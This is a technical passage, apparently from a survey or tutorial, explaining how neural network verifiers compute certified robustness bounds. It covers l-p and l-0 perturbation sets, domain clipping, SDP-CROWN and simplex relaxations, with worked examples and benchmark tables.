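For the l-1 ball, the verifier sorts the features by |a_i|, largest first. It moves the first feature as far as its range allows, then the second, and so on until the total change reaches ε. In the example, the third feature moves by 0.05 and the second by the other 0.05, which gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.55. This greedy method is exact because shifting any of the change from a feature with a larger |a_i| to one with a smaller |a_i| would make the total decrease smaller.

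Croce and Hein prove the same rule for the steepest step of an attack. They also calculate that this step typically changes more than 2ε features when the pixel values are random and uniform between 0 and 1, or more than 24 features at ε = 12. A feature can then move by 1/2 on average before it reaches 0 or 1, so a budget of ε covers about 2ε features. Without the limits on pixel values, the step would change only one feature.

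The split from the intersection rule gives the same number. For the lower bound, we can split a into (2, −3, 3) + (0, 0, 3). Over the l-1 ball, the first part can reduce the bound by at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Over the valid range, the second can reduce it by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The total is 0.45, so no permitted change can reduce the bound by more. Alone, the ball gives a lower bound of 0.4 and the range gives −1.8, so taking the better of the two would give a bound 0.15 looser than the intersection does.

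For the l-2 ball, the worst change without limits is −sa, where s = ε/‖a‖_2. If this takes some features past their limits, the verifier fixes those features at their limits and distributes the remaining length among the others in proportion to their coefficients. The factor s for the remaining features grows each time, so more of them may reach their limits, but the fixed features never have to move back. In the example, the third feature stops at −0.05. The remaining length is √(0.1² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.087, the first two coefficients have norm √13 ≈ 3.61, and the bound is about 1 − 0.3 − 0.31 = 0.39.

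The same problem can be solved by searching over one number λ > 0. Every d in the ball satisfies

a·d ≥ a·d + (λ/2)(‖d‖_2² − ε²),

because the last term is zero or negative. The right-hand side splits into a separate problem for each feature, whose solution is d_i = −a_i/λ, cut off at the feature's limits. A larger λ gives a shorter d, and the best λ is the one that makes its length exactly ε, here about 41.6. (If even the corner with every feature at its worst limit lies inside the ball, that corner is the answer.)

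The verifier can safely stop early if it uses the right-hand side. At λ = 50, the right-hand side gives a lower bound of 0.3825, slightly below the exact value of 0.3878. The linear bound at the corresponding point d is 0.44, which is too high to be a valid lower bound.

Clipping the worst point of the whole ball to the valid range is exact for l-infinity, because the features move independently, but it can fail for l-1. In the l-1 example, it moves only the third feature, by −0.05, and gives 0.7 instead of 0.55 because the rest of the budget goes unused. Croce and Hein found a related mistake in earlier l-1 attacks, which projected a point onto the ball and then onto the range. Those attacks could not reach some permitted images, and exact projection made almost all of the attacks stronger. The mistake only weakens an attack, but in a verifier the clipped point can produce a false certificate.

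The valid range also increases the largest certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solve the inverse problem of finding the smallest change that alters the class given by a linear approximation of the classifier while the pixels stay in range. Their algorithms take on the order of n log n steps for n features. In the example, with a and b held fixed, the range increases the radius from 0.091 to 0.14 for the l-infinity ball, from 0.143 to 0.20 for the l-2 ball, and from 0.167 to 0.28 for the l-1 ball.

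### Adding a linear constraint

Other knowledge about the inputs can often be written as g·x + h ≤ 0. Suppose the second feature can exceed the first by at most 0.1, so x2 − x1 − 0.1 ≤ 0. The worst corner of the clipped l-infinity box, (0.4, 0.6, 0), violates this constraint, so the true minimum must be above 0.2.

To use the constraint, choose any multiplier β ≥ 0. For every permitted x, the product β(g·x + h) is zero or negative, so adding it cannot increase the linear bound:

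a·x + b ≥ (a + βg)·x + b + βh.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear function, and the box formula gives its minimum:

D(β) = (a + βg)⁺·L + (a + βg)⁻·U + b + βh.

Here L and U are the limits of the box, as before. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound D(β), so the verifier searches for the β that makes D(β) largest. This maximization is the Lagrangian dual of the constrained problem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the maximum of D(β) equals the true minimum of the constrained problem whenever some input in the box satisfies the constraint.

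The verifier can find the best β without a general optimizer. As β grows, the worst corner of the box changes only when an entry of a + βg changes sign, at β = −a_i/g_i. Between these breakpoints, D is linear, with slope equal to g·x + h at the current worst corner. A positive slope means that this corner violates the constraint, so β should increase. The verifier sorts the breakpoints and stops where the slope first becomes zero or negative, which takes on the order of n log n steps.

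In the example, the breakpoints are 2 and 3. D starts at 0.2 and rises with slope 0.1 to 0.4 at β = 2. The worst value of the first feature then switches from 0.4 to 0.6, and D falls to 0.3 at β = 3. At β = 5 it gives a bound of −0.3, which is valid but useless. The maximum of D is 0.4, so the true minimum is also 0.4, at x = (0.5, 0.6, 0).

Zhou and colleagues note that this is a continuous knapsack problem, in which the solver may take fractions of items and fills the knapsack in order of value per unit of weight. These ratios are the breakpoints. The l-1 greedy rule works the same way, except that each unit of change uses the same amount of budget.

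With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. Zhou and colleagues improve one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed, a method called coordinate ascent. They make a single pass, which may miss the best combination but always gives a valid bound. If the smallest value of g·x + h over the box is above 0, no point in the box satisfies that constraint, so the input set is empty and there is nothing to prove.

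### Splitting the input box

Many of the constraints in a verifier come from branch-and-bound. Its simplest form, input splitting, cuts the input box in two along one feature.

Splitting a box improves a linear bound only when a and b are recomputed for each half, since a smaller box gives narrower pre-activation ranges and tighter ReLU lines. If a and b stay fixed, the lowest value over the two halves is the lowest value over the whole box, by the union rule.

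In the small network from the first section, z3 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and both pixels range from −1 to 1. The linear upper bound was z3 ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2. Cutting the box at x1 = 0 tightens this bound. In the half with x1 ≥ 0, both pre-activations range from −1 to 2, and the new upper lines give z3 ≤ (4/3)(x1 + 1), which is at most 2.67. The other half gives at most 1.33, so the bound for the whole box is 2.67. If we also cut the first half at x2 = 0, one of the two ReLUs becomes stable in each piece, and the bound falls to 2.5.

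Cutting each of n input features once produces 2^n boxes, so input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark. For image classifiers, verifiers usually split on a hidden neuron instead, with its pre-activation z ≤ 0 in one branch and z ≥ 0 in the other, so the ReLU is linear in both.

### Domain clipping

A verifier that fails to prove a whole box safe has usually still proved part of it safe. If the margin has the linear lower bound a·x + b, every input with a·x + b > 0 is verified. Only inputs with a·x + b ≤ 0 need more work, and this linear constraint requires no extra computation. Zhou and colleagues use such constraints to remove parts of the box, a technique they call domain clipping.

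In the three-feature example with an l-infinity radius of 0.2 and the valid range, the box is [0.3, 0.7] × [0.3, 0.7] × [0, 0.25], and the lowest value of the linear bound is −0.3. To find the new upper limit for x1, we set the other features to the values that minimize the bound, x2 = 0.7 and x3 = 0. The constraint becomes 2x1 − 0.9 ≤ 0, so x1 is at most 0.45. The same calculation gives x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≤ 0.05. The clipped box has less than 2% of the original volume.

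The lowest value of this linear bound is still −0.3 because the worst corner remains in the box. However, the smaller box narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons, and their new ReLU lines can give a better bound on the margin. The verifier can narrow those ranges without another backward pass by concretizing the stored linear bounds again. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per box, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the linear bounds.

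Neuron splits also provide constraints. If a branch assumes z ≤ 0, any linear lower bound on z must also be at most 0. This condition keeps every input that belongs in the branch, but may also admit some inputs with z > 0.

Zhou and colleagues use the constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, as described above, and uses the smaller box for every neuron. Complete clipping keeps the constraints themselves and solves the dual problem separately for each selected neuron, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

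Their two-input example shows the difference. The network computes

f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), with z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6 and z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7,

for x1 from −1 to 2 and x2 from −2 to 1. They want to prove f ≥ 0, but the linear bound on the full box gives only −19/6. In the branch z1 ≤ 0, relaxed clipping reduces the box to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7. The largest possible z2 is then about −2.7, so the second ReLU always outputs 0. The first still appears to range from −2 to 2, and a lower line with slope 1 gives f ≥ −2. Complete clipping finds that z1 is at most 0 and z2 at most −3. Both ReLUs output 0, and the branch is verified.

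A lower line with slope 0 would have verified the branch after relaxed clipping as well, so the failure comes partly from the choice of slope. The proof also covers only one branch. The property is false in the other, where the output at x = (2, 1) is 1 − 2 = −1.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods inside α,β-CROWN on three competition benchmarks that use input splitting: ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability of neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties verified.

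| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The relaxed version in the table splits each box first and then clips both halves with the constraint from the parent box. Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys the extra work per subproblem made it slower than no clipping. The number of verified properties changed only on ACAS Xu, where it rose from 138 to 139.

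Clipping helped more on harder control problems, where the verifier had to cover a large range of physical states. For one two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping took about 22 hours. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

The gains were smaller but fairly consistent on image classifiers, where verification used neuron splits. With the β-CROWN verifier, clipping raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet. On a small vision transformer, verified accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time for verified images fell from 22 to 11 seconds.

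Much of the speed comes from the sorting method. On one difficult ACAS Xu property, Zhou and colleagues compared it with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, over 30 million bound calculations. The sorting method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds when limited to 10 iterations. Their average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007. PDLP, a solver designed for very large problems, failed to return a usable bound in 48% of cases under the same 10-iteration limit.

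Refining every neuron is not always worthwhile. On Tiny ImageNet, complete clipping of 20 selected neurons per layer left an average of 342 subproblems and took 15.1 seconds, while refining all neurons left 278 but took 22.7 seconds. Relaxed clipping is fast enough to use everywhere, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it can remove less when the input has many features. A constraint on thousands of pixels may cut a corner off the box without tightening any single pixel's limits. Chiu and colleagues add that domain clipping and related methods typically become less effective as the perturbation radius grows, because more neurons become unstable and their relaxations loosen.

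## Why exact concretization can still give loose bounds

The minimum of a linear bound over an l-2 ball is exact, but the bound itself is usually derived from a box of pre-activation values. The verifier computes a separate interval for each pre-activation and draws the ReLU lines over those intervals. Together the intervals form the box, which contains combinations that no input in the ball can produce, and the linear bound has to hold for those combinations too. When the verifier minimizes over the ball in the last step, a and b already include this looseness.

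Two ReLUs are enough to show the effect. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, use the function

f(x) = −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)

on the l-2 ball of radius 1 around 0. Each feature ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is 0.5x + 0.5, and replacing both ReLUs gives f(x) ≥ −0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 1. Over the box, the lowest value of this bound is −2. Over the ball it is about −1.707, because the coefficient vector has length 0.707. The true minimum of f is −√2, or about −1.414, at x1 = x2 = 0.707.

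Both intervals are exact here because each feature reaches −1 and 1 inside the ball, but the two features cannot reach those values at the same time. Each upper line equals its ReLU only at −1 and 1, so both lines are exact only at the four corners of the box, which all lie outside the ball. For example, if x1 = 1, then x2 must be 0, where the upper line for x2 is 0.5 too high.

A bound built for the ball can keep the same coefficients and change only the constant. Since ReLU(x) − 0.5x = 0.5|x|, the bound must subtract the largest value of 0.5(|x1| + |x2|), which is 1 over the box but only 0.707 over the ball. The new bound, −0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.707, has a minimum of −1.414 over the ball, which equals the true minimum.

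The gap widens if we add up n ReLUs instead of two:

| Set used for the ReLU lines | Set used in the last step | General formula | n = 2 | n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Box | −n | −2 | −784 |
| Box | Ball | −(n + √n)/2 | −1.707 | −406 |
| Ball | Ball | −√n | −1.414 | −28 |

In this example, using the ball in the last step removes exactly half of the loss for any n, and the other half remains in the constant.

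In principle, a linear bound can give the true minimum, because a constant equal to that minimum is a valid linear lower bound. In practice, a verifier searches a small family of bounds that it can compute, all of which are valid on the whole box containing the ball. The box has corners far outside the ball, and a bound that must hold there is usually lower inside the ball than one that only has to hold on the ball.

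### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN takes the coefficient vector from the usual box relaxation and recomputes the constant for an l-2 ball. Take one ReLU layer whose pre-activations z lie in a ball with center y and radius ρ, and let w contain the weights of the ReLU outputs in the sum to be bounded. Theorem 4.1 states that for any coefficient vector a and any λ > 0,

w·ReLU(z) ≥ a·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖y‖_2²) + ‖φ‖_2²/λ] for every z in the ball,

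where φ_i = min(w_i − a_i − λy_i, a_i + λy_i, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive this from semidefinite programming (SDP), which optimizes over matrices that can represent products of pairs of neurons. Earlier SDP verifiers used about n² such products for a layer of n neurons, and their running time grew roughly as n³. SDP-CROWN needs only one extra number per layer, λ.

The formula also follows from the penalty that handled the valid pixel range in the previous section. Adding (λ/2)(‖z − y‖_2² − ρ²), which is never positive in the ball, to w·ReLU(z) − a·z gives a lower bound that splits into a separate problem for each neuron:

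1. For z_i ≥ 0, the terms in z_i are (λ/2)z_i² + (w_i − a_i − λy_i)z_i.
2. For z_i ≤ 0, they are (λ/2)|z_i|² + (a_i + λy_i)|z_i|.
3. For t ≥ 0, the lowest value of (λ/2)t² + kt is −min(k, 0)²/(2λ). The lower of the two cases is therefore −φ_i²/(2λ).
4. Adding these values over all neurons, together with the constant part of the penalty, gives the formula.

The parameter λ sets the penalty for moving away from the center. Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the best one. In the two-ReLU example, w = (−1, −1), a = (−0.5, −0.5) and y = 0, so φ = (−0.5, −0.5) and the constant is −½(λ + 0.5/λ). At λ = 0.25 the constant is −1.125, which is worse than the −1 from the box. The best choice, λ = 0.707, gives −0.707.

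When the ball is centered at 0, Chiu and colleagues prove that the best possible constant for a given coefficient vector φ is −ρ‖φ‖_2. The box relaxation gives −ρ‖φ‖_1 with the same coefficients. The l-1 norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its l-2 norm, so the best constant can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the box constant.

This result covers only a single ReLU layer and a ball centered at 0, and it concerns the constant, not the final bound. The factor √n is a maximum, although one passage in the paper describes it as a minimum. Reaching it requires all entries of φ to have the same size. If only one entry is nonzero, the two norms are equal and there is no improvement.

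A deep network needs a ball for every layer. The verifier can center each ball on the network's pre-activations at x0 and set its radius to ρ times the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The balls remain valid after each activation because ReLU never increases the distance between two points. During the backward pass, the verifier applies the formula for the constant at each layer, and it tunes the λ values together with the lower slopes α by gradient steps.

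Chiu and colleagues work through a three-layer network that computes −|x1 − x2| on the ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). The backward pass ends with the coefficient vector (0, 0), so concretization has nothing left to minimize and the lower bound is just the constant term. The box relaxation gives −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −1.414, the true minimum. However, the box relaxation in this comparison used IBP ranges of −2 to 2 for the second layer. Backward passes would have given ranges of −1.414 to 1.414, with which the box relaxation also reaches −1.414, so tighter intermediate bounds can provide some of the same improvement.

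### Comparison with Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. The product of the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices is an upper limit on this constant, and it gives a very simple lower bound on the margin:

margin at x0 − ρ × (product of the spectral norms),

where the last factor is the length of the weight vector that computes the margin from the last hidden layer. This bound ignores which ReLUs are active, and it assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it possibly can.

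It nevertheless did much better than ordinary bound propagation on ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Chiu and colleagues used the first 200 test images and an l-2 radius of 8/255:

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN, with branch-and-bound | 5% | 289 s |
| Product of layer Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
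| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Ceiling from attacks | 72.5% | – |

The ceiling is the share of images that the network classified correctly under attack. The Lipschitz bound does well because it tracks the length of the whole perturbation from layer to layer, whereas α-CROWN tracks a separate interval for each neuron. SDP-CROWN uses both lengths and linear bounds.

A better optimizer would not have let α-CROWN match SDP-CROWN. LP-All relaxes each neuron linearly and solves the resulting problem, using the exact l-2 ball as its input constraint and the tightest ranges such a relaxation allows. On a small CIFAR-10 network called CNN-C, it verified 24.5% of images, the same as α-CROWN, while SDP-CROWN verified 42.5%. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, LP-All verified 9% and SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%.

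Other methods verified more images than SDP-CROWN on that MNIST network. GCP-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound and extra linear constraints, verified 41%, and a full SDP verifier reached 53%, with a ceiling of 54%. The full SDP method took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow for every other network in the comparison.

Two choices in these experiments affect how well the results generalize. First, Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which favors both the Lipschitz bound and SDP-CROWN. Second, 8/255 is a small radius for the l-2 norm. It allows one colour value to change by eight brightness steps, or 64 values to change by one step each. The typical attack radius of 0.5 from the previous section is about 16 times as large.

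### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

Networks trained without control of their Lipschitz constants are harder, because the radius grows too quickly from layer to layer. In a later paper, Chiu and colleagues introduced affine-image SDP-CROWN for such networks. They divide the looseness of a relaxation into geometric loss, which comes from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger set, and functional loss, which comes from using a poor linear bound on the chosen set.

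Neurons that compute nearly the same thing show the geometric loss clearly. Let (x1, x2) lie in the disc of radius 1 around 0, and let

z1 = 0.96x1 + 0.28x2 and z2 = 0.96x1 − 0.28x2.

Suppose the margin contains ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1). The two neurons usually rise and fall together, so this difference never goes below about −0.54. But each pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, and the resulting box contains the point (z1, z2) = (1, 0), where the difference is −1. The original SDP-CROWN adds a ball or an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. In this example, the added set is a disc of radius 1.36, which also contains (1, 0), so it does not help.

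The true set of pre-activations is a thin, tilted ellipse with semi-axes of 1.36 and 0.40, and it excludes (1, 0). Affine-image SDP-CROWN describes this set as Wx + b for all x in the input ellipsoid, where W and b are the layer's weights and biases. The description is exact at the first layer. In later layers, it still preserves the relations between neurons that W creates, but it starts from an approximation of the previous layer's outputs.

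Functional loss appears when a ball is not centered at 0. Take f = −ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) again, on a ball of radius 1 around (0.9, −0.5). The true minimum is −1.9. The intervals are −0.1 to 1.9 and −1.5 to 0.5, so the box relaxation gives the coefficients −0.95 and −0.25. If the verifier keeps these coefficients, even the best constant for the ball gives a final bound of −2.14. If it can choose the coefficients freely, it can set both to 0. With λ = 1, the formula in Theorem 4.1 then gives φ = (−1.9, −0.5) and a constant of −1.9, which equals the true minimum.

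The original SDP-CROWN inherits its coefficients from α-CROWN. The new method treats them as free variables and tunes them together with the constant.

The true image of the ellipsoid is expensive to use because its bound contains a number σ that must be at least the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix. In the simplest case the matrix is

M = D Wᵀ Λ W D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the half-lengths of the input ellipsoid's axes, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one multiplier per neuron. A larger σ gives a looser bound. Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a large SDP at every step. The original method instead sets σ to the square of the spectral norm of WD times the largest multiplier, which discards most of the information about directions.

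The new method uses a diagonal-dominance condition. For any positive numbers l_1, …, l_n, no eigenvalue of M is larger than the largest of the scaled row sums

M_ii + (sum over j ≠ i of (l_j/l_i)|M_ij|).

The verifier can safely use this value for σ and tune the l_i to reduce it. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.303. With equal l_i, the row sums are 5 and 2, so σ = 5. With l_2/l_1 = 0.303, both weighted row sums are about 4.303, so σ matches the largest eigenvalue. In larger matrices, σ can stay above the largest eigenvalue even with the best l_i, especially if positive and negative entries partly cancel.

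The shortcut suits convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small window of the input. An off-diagonal entry of M can be nonzero only if its two inputs share a window. For a 4 × 4 window, each position shares a window with at most the 7 × 7 positions centered on it. The program computes only these entries, in parallel on a GPU.

The method also works with branch-and-bound. Each ReLU split adds one multiplier, and each subproblem starts from the values found for its parent. Chiu and colleagues keep the multipliers for the affine image fixed after the first problem, so the program computes the most computationally intensive term only once.

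Their results, again on l-2 balls, are:

| Network and radius | Attack ceiling | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained for a small Lipschitz constant* | | | | | | |
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 50.5% | 1.5% | 29% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
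| *Trained without Lipschitz control* | | | | | | |
| MNIST CNN-small, normal training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 0% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The Lipschitz bound fails completely on the last four networks. For CNN-A-Adv, the product of the spectral norms is about 632, compared with about 5 for ConvLarge. The original SDP-CROWN uses the same norms for its balls and verified only 9% of images on CNN-A-Adv, even with the intervals as additional constraints. Affine-image SDP-CROWN raised this to 39.5%, and branch-and-bound raised it to 49%.

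Branch-and-bound was much less useful when added to a box relaxation. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN verified 12.5% of images and averaged 122 seconds per image, with a 150-second limit. Affine-image SDP-CROWN took 25 seconds without branch-and-bound and 49 seconds with it.

The two halves of the table reflect different improvements. For the networks with small Lipschitz constants, Chiu and colleagues used the same balls as before and did not add the affine image, so the gains without branch-and-bound come from the free coefficients. For the other networks, they added the affine image, but only at the first layer. In further tests on those networks, the free coefficients, the affine image and the tuned l_i each tightened the bounds. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

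### l-1 balls and simplexes

Chiu and colleagues extend their theorem to every l-p ball, although their experiments cover only l-2. For p between 1 and 2, the new formula does not depend on p, so an l-1 ball gets the same constant as the larger l-2 ball of the same radius. Concretization is the only step where the verifier uses the l-1 ball's tighter shape.

*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Behl, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) builds a relaxation specifically for this shape. It works with the simplex, the set of vectors with no negative entries and a sum of at most 1. In two dimensions, this is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn an l-1 ball into a simplex, the paper gives each feature two variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, and absorbs the change of variables into the first layer's weights. Simplexes also occur in text models. For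 example, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) encloses the permitted word substitutions in a simplex.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b) for x in a simplex. ReLU is convex, so its value at an average of several points is at most the average of its values there. Every x in the simplex is an average of the corners in exactly one way, with weight x_i on the i-th corner and the remaining weight on the origin. This gives the upper bound

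ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ ReLU(b) + (sum over i of x_i[ReLU(w_i + b) − ReLU(b)]).

Behl and colleagues prove that this inequality, together with the ReLU itself as a lower bound, describes the convex hull of the neuron's inputs and outputs, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron over the simplex can be tighter.

The usual upper line depends only on the range of the pre-activation, so it gives the same bound for all inputs with the same pre-activation. The new bound depends on the whole input vector. In an example from Behl and colleagues, w = (2, 1) and b = −1.25. The pre-activation ranges from −1.25 to 0.75, and the usual line gives an upper bound of 0.75x1 + 0.375x2. The neuron's output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the new bound is 0.75x1. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.25, the new bound gives 0.375 and the usual line gives 0.5625.

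The convex hull over a box is harder to describe, and can require exponentially many inequalities, because a point in a cube can be written as an average of the corners in more than one way. It also does not suit an l-1 ball. In the same example, the exact hull over the unit square allows an output of 0.875 at (0.5, 0.5), which is a looser bound than the usual line gives with the simplex's own range.

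The two-ReLU function from the start of this section shows the benefit on the l-1 ball of radius 1. Drawing the lines over the box and using the l-1 ball only in the last step gives a bound of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The simplex version bounds each ReLU from above by the variable for an increase in that feature. The two increases add up to at most 1, so the bound is −1, the true minimum.

For later layers, Behl and colleagues find a new simplex around each layer's outputs. The sum of the outputs is a convex function of the layer's inputs, so its maximum over a simplex is at a corner. They evaluate the layer at every corner, take the largest sum, and divide the outputs by it. The scaled outputs are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so they lie in a simplex too. This simplex can be loose, so the verifier also keeps the usual upper line and tunes a weighted average of the two. Computing one bound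 takes about as long as two backward passes, which is twice as long as CROWN takes.

They compared this method with the same solver using only the usual upper line. Both methods had the same intermediate bounds and the same running time, 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image:

| Network and l-1 radius | Attack ceiling | Usual line | With simplex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide, 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
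| CIFAR-10 Base, 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep, 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 VNN Big, 0.2 | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

On the MNIST network, an exact linear programming solver reached 45.2% with the new relaxation but took about 72 seconds per image. The fast solver's result is therefore close to the exact one. A method based on the convex hull over a box reached 43.0% in about 4.5 seconds. Even the exact solver's result is far below the upper limit set by attacks, so the gap must come from the relaxation, the intermediate bounds, or attacks that miss harmful inputs.

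In a second experiment, Behl and colleagues used a classifier that combines a photograph of a dish with its recipe, and allowed the recipe to change to any text made from a 1,000-word vocabulary. The classifier averages the word vectors, so the possible word frequencies form a simplex. For one training setting, verified accuracy rose from 17.9% to 42.2%. Attacks put an upper limit of 84.7% on this figure.

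### Limits that remain for l-infinity balls

An l-infinity ball is a box, so its features vary independently. If the pre-activations also filled their box, α-CROWN would lose nothing in that layer, because for some choice of slopes its linear bound and the weighted sum of ReLUs have the same minimum over the box. This explains much of the difference between α-CROWN's results for l-infinity and l-2 balls.

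The mismatch returns when a weight matrix mixes the features. In the small network from the first section, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2, but together they fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box. The box relaxation gave z3 ≤ x1 + 2. Over the diamond, the constant only has to bound 0.5(|z1| + |z2|), which is at most 1. This gives z3 ≤ x1 + 1 and lowers the upper bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

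In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how loose the bounds remain for l-infinity balls when a verifier uses the best convex relaxation of each activation function over its interval. They solved a linear program for every hidden neuron and every margin, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 CPU-years. They also proved that a class of dual methods has the same limit.

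The exact solutions improved only modestly on a fast backward pass. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples and tested at ε = 0.1, the backward pass could not rule out errors on 71.3% of test images. The best relaxation reduced this to 61.6%, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit reduced it to 34.4%. Attacks succeeded on 15.9%. In a comparison on only ten images, the changes found by attacks were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii across the normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks.

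Training can narrow the gap between the best relaxation's bound and the exact error rate. When Salman and colleagues tested the same architecture after training it on the bounds from Wong and Kolter's dual method, the exact error rate at ε = 0.1 was 14.5%, and the best relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.2%.

They list the separate intervals as one source of looseness, along with the errors that unstable ReLUs add, which build up from layer to layer. Matching the relaxation to the input set mainly addresses the separate intervals. The simplex bound still treats one neuron at a time, but it goes beyond the limit measured by Salman and colleagues because it uses the neuron's whole input vector instead of a single range.

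Relaxing several neurons together is another way past that limit, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations have a convex barrier of their own, so they do not guarantee an exact answer either. They can become exact if the verifier divides the input set into suitable convex pieces, or if it rewrites the network with a polynomial number of extra ReLU neurons. Single-neuron relaxations cannot become exact by adding neurons in this way, and they need more pieces.

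## Changes to a few pixels or one patch

The perturbation sets so far limit how far the features can move. Some attackers can instead change only a few pixels of an image, or only the part of a scene that a sticker covers, but they can give those pixels any value. The verifier then has to allow for large changes to a small number of features, whichever ones the attacker chooses.

In the few-pixel case, the perturbation set contains every valid image that differs from x0 in at most t pixels. This is the l-0 ball of radius t, so called because the l-0 "norm" of a change counts its nonzero entries. (It is not a true norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same.) For each choice of t pixels, the permitted images form a box, and the l-0 ball is the union of these boxes. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 16 billion sets of four, so checking each box separately soon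 becomes impractical as t grows.

### The t worst pixels

With a fixed linear bound, the worst few-pixel change is easy to find because each pixel affects the bound separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and pixel i starts at x0_i, changing it alone can move the bound by as little as

c_i = min(−a_i x0_i, a_i(1 − x0_i)).

The first term sets the pixel to 0 and the second sets it to 1. The contribution c_i is never positive. A permitted image changes at most t pixels, so it cannot lower the bound by more than the t lowest contributions combined. Moving those t pixels to their worst values achieves exactly this decrease, which gives

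lower number = a·x0 + b + (sum of the t lowest c_i).

For a linear upper bound, the verifier replaces the minimum with a maximum and adds the t highest contributions. The running time grows linearly with the number of pixels, as it does for a box.

In the three-feature example, a = (2, −3, 6) and x0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.05), and the bound equals 1.0 at x0. The contributions are −1, −1.5 and −0.3. The lower bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for t = 1 and 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 for t = 2. The third feature has the largest coefficient but the smallest effect, because it can fall by only 0.05. Choosing the feature with the largest |a_i| would give a bound of 0.7 for t = 1, which is too high to be valid.

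Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used an earlier form of the rule for a network's first layer. This form subtracts the t largest values of |a_i|, as if every pixel could move by 1 in either direction. The resulting bound is valid for pixels between 0 and 1 but can be much looser. In the example, it is 1 − 6 = −5 for t = 1.

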